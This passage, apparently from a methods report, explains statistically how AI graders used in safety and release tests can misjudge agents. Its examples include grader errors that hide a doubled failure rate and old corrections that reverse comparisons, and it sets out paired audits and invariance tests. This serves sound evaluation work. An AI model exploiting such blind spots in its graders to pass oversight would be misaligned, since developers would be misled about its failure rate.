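No grader confidently chose the worse version in any of the 20 pairs of coding agents, but one did in one of Li's comparisons of customer-service agents. On τ-bench's retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 28.9% of conversations by the database check, and GPT-4o failed 38.0%. GPT-6 Sol, as the grader, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead, with an interval from 11.8 to 24.1. The comparison error was nearly 27 points, of which about 8 came from the grader's very low J of 0.11 and about 19 from differential error. The other three graders chose the right agent but overstated its lead.

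The reversal probably stems from the rule, described earlier, against messaging the customer and using a tool in the same turn. The database check ignores this rule. Claude broke it an average of 7.4 times per successful retail conversation, compared with 0.5 times for GPT-4o. Across retail and airline tasks, GPT-6 Sol flagged 350 of Claude's successful conversations and mentioned the rule in 31.7% of its explanations. It flagged 236 of GPT-4o's successful conversations and never mentioned the rule in its explanations.

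Going by those figures, the rule could account for the whole difference in false alarms. GPT-6 Sol flagged about 90% of Claude's successful conversations and 68% of GPT-4o's. Without the roughly 111 flags that cited the rule, Claude's rate would be about 61%. This is only a rough check, because Li identified the explanations by keyword, and the grader might have flagged some of those conversations for other reasons.

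Whether the grader was wrong depends on the standard. A company that cares about following the policy might agree with GPT-6 Sol, while one that cares about completing the customer's request would agree with the database check. The developer needs to choose the standard before comparing the agents, because statistical correction can't determine which behaviour counts as a failure.

### The paired audit

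Neither worked case could mislead a developer who had reference labels for a random sample of both systems' outputs. Correcting the new score with the old system's error rates is no substitute, because those rates may have changed. The next section deals with that shortcut, which led to a confident reversal in Fiedler's tests on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Li recommends a paired audit instead, which works as follows:

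1. Draw tasks at random from the test, without looking at the grader's verdicts.
2. Obtain a reference label for each system's output on every sampled task, ideally from people who don't know which system produced it.
3. Score each task +1 if only the new system failed, −1 if only the old system failed, and 0 otherwise. The average score estimates D.
4. Calculate the interval by treating each task as one observation, even if each system attempted it several times.

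Pairing saves labels because both systems face the same tasks, so differences in difficulty largely cancel. Suppose that, of the 1,000 tasks in the first worked case, both versions fail on 20, only the old version fails on another 20, and only the new version fails on 60. A paired audit would need about 385 tasks, or 770 labels, for an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point regression. Separate random samples from each version would need about 1,100 labels in total. A typical paired audit of 385 tasks would estimate a 4-point rise in the failure rate, with an interval from about 1.2 to 6.8 points, while the grader's results alone show a fall.

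The grader's verdicts can still contribute. PPI++, described in the previous section, works on differences as well as on single rates:

estimated difference = average labelled difference + λ × (average graded difference on all tasks − average graded difference on labelled tasks)

The labelled tasks are a random sample, so the last two averages have the same expected value. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the grader treats the two systems differently. But if the labellers or tests that supply the reference labels make more mistakes on one system than on the other, the estimate will include that difference.

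Li checked these intervals by drawing simulated audits from datasets in which every output already had a reference label. On the web-agent tasks, the 95% PPI++ interval contained the true difference in 89.8% of audits with 20 tasks, 93.3% with 40, 94.1% with 80 and 94.5% with 160. On the coding tasks, coverage rose from 89.5% with 20 tasks to 94.4% with 160. Coverage falls short in small audits because the evaluator has to choose λ from the same few labels. Li suggests using the slightly wider intervals based on Student's t-distribution, and treats 40 tasks as a rough minimum.

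Intervals based only on the grader's verdicts contained the true difference in 80% of the coding comparisons, 77% of the web-agent comparisons and half of the τ-bench retail comparisons.

These results come from tasks that agents often fail, and 40 tasks will be too few for most safety tests. In the first worked case, the versions differ on 8% of tasks, so an audit of 20 tasks would have a 19% chance of including none of those tasks and showing no difference.

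### Why the grader saves few labels

Li also compared the average width of the intervals in audits of 80 tasks, in percentage points:

| Method | Coding agents | Web agents |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 14.9 | 15.8 |
| Ordinary PPI | 19.8 | 17.6 |
| PPI++ | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| Labelling more tasks where the grader's two verdicts differ | 15.0 | 14.6 |

PPI++ narrowed the interval by about 5% for coding agents and 13% for web agents. Ordinary PPI did worse than ignoring the grader. Oversampling tasks where the grader flagged one system and passed the other was no better than random sampling with PPI++.

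Dorner and colleagues explain part of this with a general limit. With unlimited graded outputs, the best unbiased method multiplies the effective number of labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ² is the squared correlation from the previous section. They prove that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the grader is right at least half the time but no more often than the model under test succeeds. The grader can then at most double the effective number of labels.

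Safety tests easily meet this condition because failures are rare. The model in the running example produces acceptable outputs 96% of the time, and the grader agrees with the labels 94.8% of the time, slightly less often than a rule that passed everything would. The limit of two therefore applies, and the actual multiplier is about 1.56.

On two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found gains above a factor of two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the grader's stated probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little, but the gain stayed below a factor of two when the model under test was stronger than the grader. The limit is higher if grading is easier than the task. A grader with half as many errors as the model has failures could in principle multiply the value of labels by up to four. In the running example, such a grader would make at most 20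 errors per 1,000 outputs, but the actual grader makes 52.

An AI grader saves even fewer labels when comparing two versions of an agent than when estimating a single failure rate. The two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so there are few differences to detect, and the grader's errors on the two outputs obscure those differences. Arawjo notes that in a paired design, the correlation that matters is between the paired differences. For Li's coding agents, the grader's median correlation with the test results was 0.31 for a single version's outcomes and 0.21 for differences between versions. The multiplier on labels fell from 1.13 to 1.08 for these agents and from 1.64 to 1.30 for web agents.

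The graders also seem to be least accurate on the tasks that matter most for a comparison, those where the two agents' outcomes differ. Among web agents, J was 0.55 on these tasks and 0.67 on tasks where both agents had the same outcome.

Better use of the same verdicts might help. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tested PPI++ on 5,360 human comparisons and found only a marginal gain, because the grader's preferences were weakly correlated with people's. A modified version, which uses a statistical model to identify comparisons where the grader is likely to agree with people, had lower error at every sample size tested. Averaging the yes-or-no verdicts of Li's three coding graders raised the multiplier for paired differences from 1.08 to 1.15, but it requires running three graders.

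The number of tasks to label can be estimated in advance. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference D at the usual 5% significance level, on tasks like those in the test, it is approximately:

tasks = 7.85 × (share of tasks on which the systems differ − D²) × (1 − ρ²) / D²

Here ρ is the correlation for paired differences, and setting it to zero gives the number of audit tasks needed without a grader. In the first worked case, if the grader's errors on the two versions are independent, ρ² is about 0.13, so the grader reduces the audit from 385 tasks to about 333 at best.

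Li gives a less favourable example. If two versions differ on 25% of tasks and their failure rates are 5 points apart, an audit needs about 778 tasks without a grader and 613 with one as informative as the median web-agent grader. That is more tasks than many benchmarks contain. If the developer only needs to know which version did better on a particular pool of 300 tasks, the audit needs 217 tasks without the grader and 202 with it. Li therefore suggests using automated verdicts to choose which comparisons to audit, and basing the release decision on the audit's labels.

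## Deciding whether an old correction can be reused

Labelling is usually the slowest part of a release test, so a developer who has measured a grader's error rates on the old version may want to apply them to the new version's flag rate. This is called a transported correction. In the hidden regression from the previous section, it turns the new version's flag rate of 7.8% into a failure rate of (0.078 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 3.3%. The true rate is 8%, so the developer would report a fall from 4% to 3.3% when the failure rate had doubled.

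### The error that remains

The new flag rate is the sum of the old false-alarm rate, the old J times the new true failure rate, and d, the differential part of the comparison error. The transported correction subtracts the old false-alarm rate and divides what is left by J:

transported estimate = true failure rate + d / J

Li and Fiedler both derive this result. The correction removes shrinkage completely but enlarges d by dividing it by J. In the hidden regression, d is −4 points and J is 0.85, so the error in the comparison is −4.7 points with the correction and −4.6 without it.

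Fiedler also shows that when an evaluator corrects both versions with the same error rates, the false-alarm rate cancels and the corrected difference is the measured difference divided by J. In the example, −0.6 / 0.85 is about −0.7. If J is above zero, a reused correction can enlarge a difference but can't reverse its sign. It also widens the confidence interval by about the same factor, so a significant result in the wrong direction will usually stay significant.

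Switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem. Fiedler proves that if PPI++ uses one model's labels to estimate another model's rate, the only λ that makes it unbiased is 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan-Gladen correction.

### When reuse beats no correction

For large samples, the transported correction is more accurate than the raw comparison when |d| / J is smaller than |d − (1 − J) × D|, where D is the true change. How small |d| must be depends on whether d hides or exaggerates the true change.

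If d hides the change, the condition simplifies to |d| < J × |D|, which is also the condition for the raw comparison to have the right sign. Reuse therefore improves the raw comparison when its sign is right and worsens it when its sign is wrong. In the hidden regression, J × D is 3.4 points and d is 4, so reuse makes the estimate worse. If the grader's sensitivity had fallen to 0.85 instead of 0.40, the raw comparison would have shown a rise of 3.0 points and the transported one 3.5, closer to the true 4.

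If d exaggerates the change, it partly cancels the shrinkage in the raw comparison. The old correction removes the shrinkage but enlarges d, so reusing it is more accurate than the raw comparison only if |d| is below J × (1 − J) / (1 + J) times |D|. That fraction is never more than about 17%. At a J of 0.85 it is about 7%, so for a true change of 4 points, d would have to be under 0.3 of a point.

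A developer can't check either condition from flag rates alone, because D and d are unknown. The conditions do show that reuse is most likely to help when the true difference is large, but close comparisons most need correcting.

### Li's tests of reuse

Li measured how often transported corrections fail on real agents. For each pair, Li estimated the grader's error rates on the old version's labelled outputs, used them to correct the new version's score, and compared the result with the true difference. The errors below are average absolute errors in percentage points.

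| Data | Comparisons | Uncorrected error | Error after reuse | Ratio | Ratio for simulated graders without differential error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents, three graders | 60 | 3.8 | 19.5 | 5.2 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Coding agents, Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 1.5 | not given |
| Web agents, 15 evaluators | 180 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 1.55 | 0.85 to 1.0 |
| Customer service, airline | 8 | about 7 | 28 | 4.0 | not given |
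| Customer service, retail | 8 | about 11 | 46 | 4.1 | not given |

Reuse made 59 of the 60 main coding comparisons worse. The new versions solved about 6 points more problems on average (D), and differential error (d) exaggerated their lead by 6.8 points. When differential error exaggerates a lead, reuse helps only if d is a small fraction of D, and here d was larger than D. The graders' median J values were between 0.19 and 0.38. Dividing 6.8 points by a J of 0.3 gives about 23 points, roughly the size of the errors Li found.

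Differential error explains only part of the harm from reuse. The correction also divides chance variation in the error rates by J. For the coding data, even simulated graders with the same error rates for every agent did 1.5 to 1.7 times worse with reuse than without it. With graders this weak and 250 tasks, reuse would therefore have been a bad idea without any differential error. But none of Li's simulations reached a ratio of 5.2, so differential error must have contributed much of the rest.

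The web-agent data are easier to interpret because the graders were better. In these data, reusing the old correction would have been harmless or slightly helpful for an even-handed grader. With the real graders, reuse made results worse in 58% of comparisons, and the ratio of 1.55 was higher than in any simulation. Reuse helped in the other 42%, so its effect on a single comparison was only slightly more predictable than chance.

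Claude Opus 5.5, which graded most but not all of the patches, did much better than the other coding graders, but its corrected scores were still less accurate on average than its raw scores. For the customer-service agents, all 16 transported corrections were worse than no correction.

Corrected scores fell below 0% or above 100% in 35% of the coding comparisons and 75% of the retail ones, and Li rounded them to 0% or 100%. A score that falls within this range without rounding is little evidence that an old correction can be reused, since the ratio for the coding comparisons with such scores was still 4.98.

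### Fiedler's simulations and the biology reversal

Fiedler simulated two models whose true accuracy differs by 5 points, with a grader whose J is 0.3 on one of them. As the grader's J on the other model rose above 0.3, the bias of the transported correction grew steadily. Once the gap in J reached 0.3, the correction was further from the truth than the raw comparison, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++, which used labels from each model, stayed comparatively stable throughout.

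Fiedler then tested reuse on MMLU-Pro, where an answer key supplies the reference labels. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each question and a model's reasoning with the final answer removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. Fiedler treated Qwen 2.5 7B as the old model, with labels for a third of the questions, and Gemma 3 12B as the new one. The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy lead over Qwen in percentage points, as graded by Mistral Large before the slash and by Gemma 4 after it.

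| Subject | True lead | Raw verdicts | Transported correction | PPI++ with labels from both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 / −11.5 | −33.0 / −21.8 | +14.9 / +13.7 |
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 / −3.8 | −8.9 / −5.7 | −0.9 / −0.8 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 / −4.0 | +12.6 / −8.1 | +1.1 / +1.0 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 / +1.2 | +20.8 / +2.9 | +4.4 / +5.5 |

The transported correction was further from the truth than the raw verdicts in all eight cases. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models, and was closer to the truth than the transported correction in seven of the eight.

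In biology, the transported correction put Gemma 3, the better model, far behind Qwen, and the 95% intervals excluded zero for both graders. Mistral Large wrongly failed about 25% of Gemma 3's correct solutions but about 1% of Qwen's. Correcting Gemma 3's score with Qwen's error rates produced a failure rate of 76%, when the true rate was 23%. The measured error rates imply a d / J of about 46 points, and the comparison was off by 38 points. The grader was so poor on Gemma 3, with a J of 0.09, that even PPI++ overstated Gemma 3's lead, and most of the PPI++ intervals missed the true value.

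The maths result is more worrying because a developer who checked only J beforehand might have reused the correction. J was moderate for both models, and the confidence interval for the gap in J included zero. Yet the transported correction reported a significant lead for Qwen when the models were nearly tied. Fiedler calculates that, for Mistral Large, the mismatch in error rates explains about 5 of the 7 points by which the correction underestimated Gemma 3's accuracy.

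The law results show that a raw comparison can be right by luck. Mistral Large overestimated both models' accuracy by 39 points, so the errors almost cancelled in the comparison. Dividing the remaining 2.5-point lead by a low J turned it into a 12.6-point lead.

### Other kinds of recalibration

Evaluators also recalibrate graders in ways that don't use sensitivity and specificity. *GAUGE* tried reweighting a grader's scores for customer-service agents by type of simulated customer, anchored to human ratings. On the data used to fit the weights, the rank correlation with a verifiable measure of success rose from 0.71 to 0.80. When the researchers held out one customer type at a time, the correlation was only 0.68, slightly worse than with no reweighting. Averaging four graders did not reduce errors among closely matched agents either, because the graders tended to misorder the same pairs.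 The only remedy that worked was not ranking pairs whose scores differed by less than their sampling noise, which halved the error rate on the remaining pairs.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, report more favourable results for reuse, though for a different purpose. Their graders output a probability that an answer was correct. Afrin and Shihab fitted a correction to those probabilities on one kind of task, such as mathematics, and applied it to another, such as summarisation. They measured the result with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The main test covered 448 transfers between eight tasks, with eight small graders.

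| Correction | Average change in Brier score (0.414 before correction) | Share of transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling fitted on the old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling fitted on the old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Temperature scaling only makes probabilities more or less extreme. Platt scaling is more flexible because it can also shift them all up or down, but it did more damage when reused. Reuse helped on average, probably because these graders were badly overconfident, but using 16 labels from the new task worked better. On four stronger graders with better initial probabilities, reused Platt scaling made results worse in 55% of transfers.

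These transfers were between tasks, not model versions, and each task had only 40 items, so the percentages may not carry over to release tests. Afrin and Shihab also prove a more general limit. Suppose a grader gives every output on a new task the same score. Without labels, a developer can't tell whether 25% or 75% of the outputs are correct, and any single corrected probability must be wrong by at least 25 points in one of those cases. So no procedure can guarantee a good correction from unlabelled outputs unless the developer assumes something about how scores relate to correctness.

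### What reuse has to assume

Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, names two assumptions behind any correction that an evaluator fits once and applies later. The labelled outputs must come from the same mix as the outputs to be corrected, and neither the grader nor the human raters can have changed in between. A new model version is likely to break the first assumption, and reuse is then justified only if some narrower feature of the grader's errors stays the same.

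**Error that depends only on the true label.** If the grader catches every failure with the same probability, regardless of how subtle it is or which model produced it, and the same holds for false alarms, then d is zero, as the Rogan-Gladen correction assumes. Medical researchers have long had reasons to doubt this assumption. Li cites two papers as evidence that a test's error rates don't carry over between populations: Ransohoff and Feinstein's *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (1978) and a 2013 article by Leeflang and colleagues on how sensitivity and specificity vary with disease prevalence.

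The spectrum effect described earlier might make the old correction wrong for a safer model. Suppose a new version fails 2% of the time. Its failures are subtler, so the grader's sensitivity drops to 0.75, and its acceptable outputs are plainer, so the false-alarm rate drops to 3%. The grader would flag 4.4% of outputs, and reusing the old correction would give an estimated failure rate of −0.7%.

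Afrin and Shihab tested a method that relies on the same assumption. It uses unlabelled scores from the new task to estimate how common correct answers are, and adjusts the probabilities to match. In simulations where only the share of correct answers changed, the method worked. On real task changes, it made 49% of transfers worse and raised the average Brier score by 0.023.

A weaker assumption is that the grader's error rates stay the same within each kind of task, and only the mix of tasks changes between versions. The developer would measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each kind of task, correct each flag rate, and add up the results. This would fix the estimate in the earlier example, where the new model failed mostly on the kind of task for which the grader's sensitivity was 0.70 instead of 0.95.

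Splitting the labels by kind of task would not fix the hidden regression. No mix of the two kinds can produce a sensitivity below 0.70, and the new version's was 0.40. Even if the developer assumed that all the new failures were on the harder kind, the corrected rate would be 0.028 / 0.65, or 4.3%, about half the true 8%. Splitting the labels also makes each estimate less certain. Only about 8 of the old model's 40 failures would be on the harder kind, and a 95% interval for a sensitivity of 0.70 measured on 8 failures runs from about 0.37 to 0.90.

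Li did not test stratified reuse directly, but did divide the comparison errors into a part that the mix of tasks could explain and a part specific to the agent. For coding agents, the agent-specific part averaged 6.4 points in absolute size and the task-mix part 3.5, so even a perfect adjustment for task would have left the larger part. For web agents, the agent-specific part averaged 4.0 points and the task-mix part 4.6, so stratifying by task would have helped more there. Stratifying by type of failure or style of output might work better than stratifying by task, but a developer can sort outputs by type of failure only after finding the failures.

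**Adjustment for features of the output.** If a grader favours long answers or certain formatting, an evaluator might estimate the size of that bias from old models and subtract it from a new model's results. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ANCHOR, which uses comparisons where people or graders choose the better of two responses. Each model has an underlying quality score based on human preferences. A grader's choice depends on the difference between two models' scores, multiplied by how strongly that grader responds to quality, plus a bias that depends on measurable features of the two responses. ANCHOR learns how strongly each grader responds to quality, along with the bias, from older models. It then estimates a new model's human score using only the graders' choices.

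An old correction can be reused only if the grader's factor and bias are the same for the new model. The measured features must also capture everything about a response that influences the grader, apart from the quality of the model that wrote it, and the new model's responses must resemble ones the graders have already judged. In simulations, Zhou and colleagues found that leaving out a grader's preference for a certain response length could misrank a new model.

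Zhou and colleagues tested ANCHOR on about 211,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, including 23,000 made by people, and treated each of 20 models in turn as new. On average, ANCHOR ranked the new model 0.55 places away from its human ranking, compared with 0.85 for the next-best method. Its estimates of the models' scores were also the most accurate. But its 95% intervals contained the human score for only 14 of the 20 models, when about 19 would be expected. The researchers note that the intervals don't account for uncertainty in the human scores, which may explain part of the shortfall.

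ANCHOR is the most promising of these approaches, but it ranks models by preference and does not estimate failure rates. A version for safety tests would have to model how the grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate vary with features of the output, and when failures are rare, there would be little data for estimating sensitivity.

The requirement that new responses resemble old ones can also fail in the cases where adjustment matters. On τ-bench, GPT-6 Sol penalised messaging the customer and using a tool in the same turn. Claude did this in every conversation, while GPT-4o did it in only 43% of its successful retail conversations, and far less often within each conversation. A correction learned from GPT-4o would have had little data on conversations like Claude's.

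Afrin and Shihab ran into an extreme version of this problem when they gave more weight to old questions that resembled the new ones. The weighting worked in simulations where it was expected to, but real questions from different tasks were so dissimilar that there were no close matches to favor, and the average Brier score was the same with and without the weighting.

### How much change would overturn the result

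A developer who has no labels for the new version can at least calculate how wrong the old error rates would have to be to change the conclusion. In the hidden regression, the transported estimate of 3.3% suggests an improvement on the old rate of 4%. With the false-alarm rate held at 5%, the estimate for the new version depends on its sensitivity as follows:

| Assumed sensitivity on the new version | Corrected failure rate |
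|---|---|
| 0.90 (the old value) | 3.3% |
| 0.75 | 4.0% |
| 0.65 | 4.7% |
| 0.40 (the true value) | 8.0% |

The apparent improvement disappears if sensitivity falls by 15 points. Li found a larger gap than that between stronger and weaker coding agents, so such a fall would not be surprising. An even smaller change in the false-alarm rate would also remove the improvement. If sensitivity stayed at 0.90 but the false-alarm rate on the new version were 4.3% instead of 5%, the corrected rate would be slightly above 4%. A change that small would be hard to detect, and a wordier or plainer style of refusal could easily cause it.

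If the conclusion holds at every error rate that the developer considers plausible, the old labels may be enough. Otherwise, someone has to label the new version's outputs. Both Li and Fiedler point out that labeling those outputs is also the only way to check whether reuse was justified, so a developer who checks avoids little of the labeling work. A developer who has the new labels could use them for a paired audit instead.

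Reusing a correction can still reduce the labeling needed when a developer expects to grade the same versions repeatedly. Fiedler suggests that once labels on each model show that a grader's error rates are stable across a set of models, later evaluations of those models can share a correction. This might suit a team that runs nightly tests on two versions already in use, provided the tasks and the grader stay much the same.

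## Testing whether a grader treats two models alike

To use one correction for several models, a team needs evidence that the grader makes errors at the same rates on all of them. Exam designers have a similar problem, because a question can favour one group of pupils over another that knows the subject equally well. Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and traits with tests, has methods for finding such questions, and most of them also work on graders.

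### Measurement invariance

A test is measurement invariant if people with the same true ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, state the definition that Meredith gave in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), for every score, every quality level y and every group g

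X is the observed score, ξ is the true quality, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. Sühr and colleagues say that comparisons between groups are valid only if invariance holds.

For a yes-or-no grader, X is the verdict, g is the model that produced the output, and ξ is whether the output is really a failure. The definition requires the grader to have equal sensitivity and specificity on both models, so it is equivalent to marginally non-differential error.

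The answer can change if ξ is a finer scale, such as severity. If a new model's failures are milder than the old one's, a grader that treats equally severe outputs alike is invariant with respect to severity, but it could still catch a smaller share of the new model's failures. An evaluator who suspects the grader of favouring one model's style should therefore compare failures of equal severity. Reusing the old sensitivity requires the grader to catch the same overall share of both models' failures, because a difference from any cause would make the old figure wrong for the new model.

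Psychometricians distinguish several levels of invariance using a model in which each score is an intercept, plus a loading times the true quality, plus noise. A yes-or-no grader fits this model, with the false-alarm rate as the intercept and J as the loading.

| Level | What the groups must share | For a yes-or-no grader and two models | What an evaluator can then compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | The qualities that the scores reflect | J is above zero on both | The direction of a change within each model |
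| Metric | The loadings as well | J is the same on both | The size of changes within each model |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Sensitivity and specificity are each the same on both | The two models' flag rates |

The example from Chouldechova and colleagues has metric but not scalar invariance, because J is 0.60 for both systems while the false-alarm rates are 16% and 30%. If a filter cut each system's true failure rate from 50% to 25%, both flag rates would fall by 15 points, and a developer could correctly conclude that the filter helped both equally. But a developer who compared the flag rates before the filter, 46% and 60%, would wrongly conclude that one system was safer. Comparing changes within a model also assumes that the change itself doesn't affect the grader's error rates.

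### Matching failures with the Mantel-Haenszel method

In psychometrics, an exam question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when equally able people from different groups have different chances of passing it. The Mantel-Haenszel method tests for DIF by sorting people into bands of similar ability and comparing the groups within each band.

To test a grader in the same way, an evaluator collects true failures from both models, sorts them into categories and compares how often the grader flags each model's failures within a category. Suppose the results are:

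| | Old model's failures flagged | New model's failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Category A | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Category B | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

The method combines the categories into a common odds ratio:

odds ratio = sum of (old flagged × new passed / total) ÷ sum of (old passed × new flagged / total)

Category A contributes 45 × 10 / 100 = 4.5 to the numerator and 5 × 40 / 100 = 2 to the denominator. Category B contributes 30 × 30 / 100 = 9 and 20 × 20 / 100 = 4. The ratio is 13.5 / 6, or 2.25.

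Within a category, the odds that the grader flags a failure are 2.25 times as high for the old model as for the new one. A ratio of 1 would mean that the grader treats the two alike. Because this is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, the same 2.25 corresponds to a 10-point gap in sensitivity in category A and a 20-point gap in category B. The 95% interval is about 1.2 to 4.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

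The evaluator should also look at each category separately. If the grader favoured the old model in one category and the new model in the other, the common ratio could be close to 1 and hide both differences.

Sorting by category also corrects for the differences in task mix described earlier. Suppose the grader catches 90% of failures in category A and 60% in category B for both models, but category A contains 80 of the old model's 100 failures and 20 of the new model's 100. The grader then catches 84 old failures and 66 new ones. The odds ratio is 2.7 without sorting by category and exactly 1 with it.

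Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, applied the method to the HarmBench results on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models in three bands of refusal ability, and simulated 5,000 sets of results without DIF to set the cutoff for it. Of the 398 requests, 13 showed DIF when the cutoff was adjusted for testing them all at once. Without that adjustment, 94 would have shown DIF, though chance alone would produce about 20.

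When Stewart and colleagues matched models separately on direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, only one of the 13 flags remained. The single score had apparently mixed different abilities. But they warn that separate matching could also have hidden real differences between developers, because they estimated each model's ability from the same requests they were testing.

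Two language models scored every reply, without human labels, so their results can't show whether DIF comes from how the developers' models behave or from how the graders interpret those models' refusals. Testing a grader requires reference labels, which also remove the need to estimate true quality from the grader's own verdicts.

DIF can also be common when the grader is not in dispute. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that an average of 48% of the questions in MGSM, a set of mathematics problems, functioned differently in other languages than in English. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the average was 32%.

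### Logistic regression

Logistic regression does the same job without cutting failures into categories. For each true failure, the evaluator models the odds that the grader flags it:

log-odds of a flag = α + β × severity + γ × model

The model variable is 1 for the old model and 0 for the new one. If γ is zero, the grader treats equally severe failures from the two models alike. Replacing severity with category in the worked example gives the same odds ratio of 2.25, because e^γ is the odds ratio.

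The regression can match on several features at once, and adding a term that multiplies severity by model can reveal that a grader treats the two models' blatant failures alike but misses the new model's subtle ones. But matching on too many features can hide a difference in the grader's error rates. If the new model writes longer replies and the grader is lenient with long replies, adjusting for length may bring γ to zero even though the grader misses more of the new model's failures.

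### Shuffling names and McNemar's test

Matching by category is rough because tasks within a category can vary in difficulty. If the models attempted the same tasks, an evaluator can match on the task itself, as Li did by shuffling agents' names among outputs with the same task and reference label.

The test works the same way when the model names are shuffled within categories. In the worked example, the grader flags 135 failures, and shuffling would give the old model 67.5 of them on average. The old model actually has 75, and only about 2% of shuffles would produce a gap that large in either direction.

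The choice of statistic affects which differences the test can detect. The statistic Li originally planned pooled failures and successes, so it was sensitive mainly to graders that passed more of the stronger agents' outputs of both kinds. Li added another that counts the two separately and can detect differences in either direction. The test should also account for repeated attempts, because one agent's attempts at a task tend to resemble each other. On τ-bench, where each agent tried each task four times, Li kept an agent's attempts at the same task together when shuffling if they had the same label.

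With only two models, this kind of test can use only the tasks that both fail. McNemar's test compares the grader's verdicts on those pairs of failures. It excludes tasks where the grader gave both models the same verdict and checks whether the rest split evenly between the two models.

In the hidden regression described earlier, both versions fail on 20 tasks. If the overall sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.40 apply to these tasks, the grader flags 18 of the old version's failures and 8 of the new version's. It might flag both versions on 7 tasks, only the old one on 11, only the new one on 1, and neither on 1. A grader that treated both versions alike would split the 12 tasks where its flags differ at least as unevenly as 11 to 1 only about 0.6% of the time.

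So 20 tasks can be enough to detect a 50-point fall in sensitivity. They would not be enough to detect a fall to 0.80, where the grader would flag 18 of the old version's failures and 16 of the new version's, and the tasks on which its verdicts differ might split 3 to 1. The test also ignores the new version's 60 other failures, which may be easier or harder to grade than the shared ones. McNemar's test can check the false-alarm rate in the same way, using tasks that both versions complete acceptably.

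### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Any of these tests can miss a real difference when there are few failures. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 at the usual 5% significance level, the number of true failures needed from each model is approximately:

failures = 7.85 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.10² ≈ 200

At a failure rate of 4%, the developer would need to label about 5,000 random outputs per model to find 200 failures. Detecting a fall in sensitivity to 0.85 would take nearly 700 failures per model. With 40 failures from each model, the number the old model has in the running example, the chance of detecting a fall to 0.80 is only about 24%. Sensitivity would have to fall to about 0.64 for the developer to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Fiedler's maths result, described earlier, shows why it is risky to treat a non-significant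 gap in J as no gap.

Equal average scores are even weaker evidence than equal error rates that a grader treats two models alike. Sühr and colleagues discuss studies that find no significant difference between the average personality scores of language models and people. Human averages are often near the middle of the scale, and a model that gives the same answer to every question can also average near the middle. Similarly, a grader that flagged 8% of outputs at random would flag every model at about the same rate.

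Equivalence testing assumes that the grader's error rates on the two models differ by a meaningful amount unless the data show otherwise. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be harmless, and then tests whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. This procedure, called two one-sided tests (TOST), shows equivalence at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

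Suppose the grader catches 36 of 40 failures from the old model and 33 of 40 from the new one. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 90% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity runs from a fall of 20 percentage points to a rise of 5. If the equivalence margin is 10 points either way, the evaluator cannot claim equivalence, because the interval extends beyond it. If the grader's true sensitivity were 0.90 on both models, the evaluator would need about 155 failures per model for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence, or about 620 with a margin of 5 points.

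*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used TOST to compare essay graders before and after updates, with a margin of 0.02 on a measure of agreement with human scores. For one update, the interval for the change ran from −0.013 to +0.030. Because the interval included zero, an ordinary test would have found no significant change, but its upper end exceeded the margin, so the result did not establish equivalence.

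The margin should depend on the decision. When failures are rare, false alarms affect a corrected rate far more than missed failures do, so the margin for false alarms has to be much tighter. Showing that two false-alarm rates of 5% are within one percentage point of each other takes about 8,100 acceptable outputs per model.

An evaluator who had labelled that many randomly chosen outputs would already know each model's failure rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. Testing for invariance is therefore a poor use of labels for a single comparison, unless the labels are easy to get, as when a program's tests supply them.

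### Graders that give scores

Many graders give a score, such as 1 to 5, instead of a yes-or-no verdict. An evaluator could convert the scores into verdicts, but this discards information. Many-facet Rasch models, which exam boards use to adjust for strict and lenient markers, keep the full scale:

log-odds of score k over score k − 1 = output quality − criterion difficulty − grader severity − threshold for step k

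To test invariance, an evaluator can subtract another term from the log-odds for each combination of grader and evaluated model. The term is zero if the grader is equally strict with every model, and a term of 0.5 would divide the odds of each step up the scale by about 1.65. Without this term, the statistical model assumes each grader has one fixed severity, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes as potentially unrealistic when raters are biased towards some subjects.

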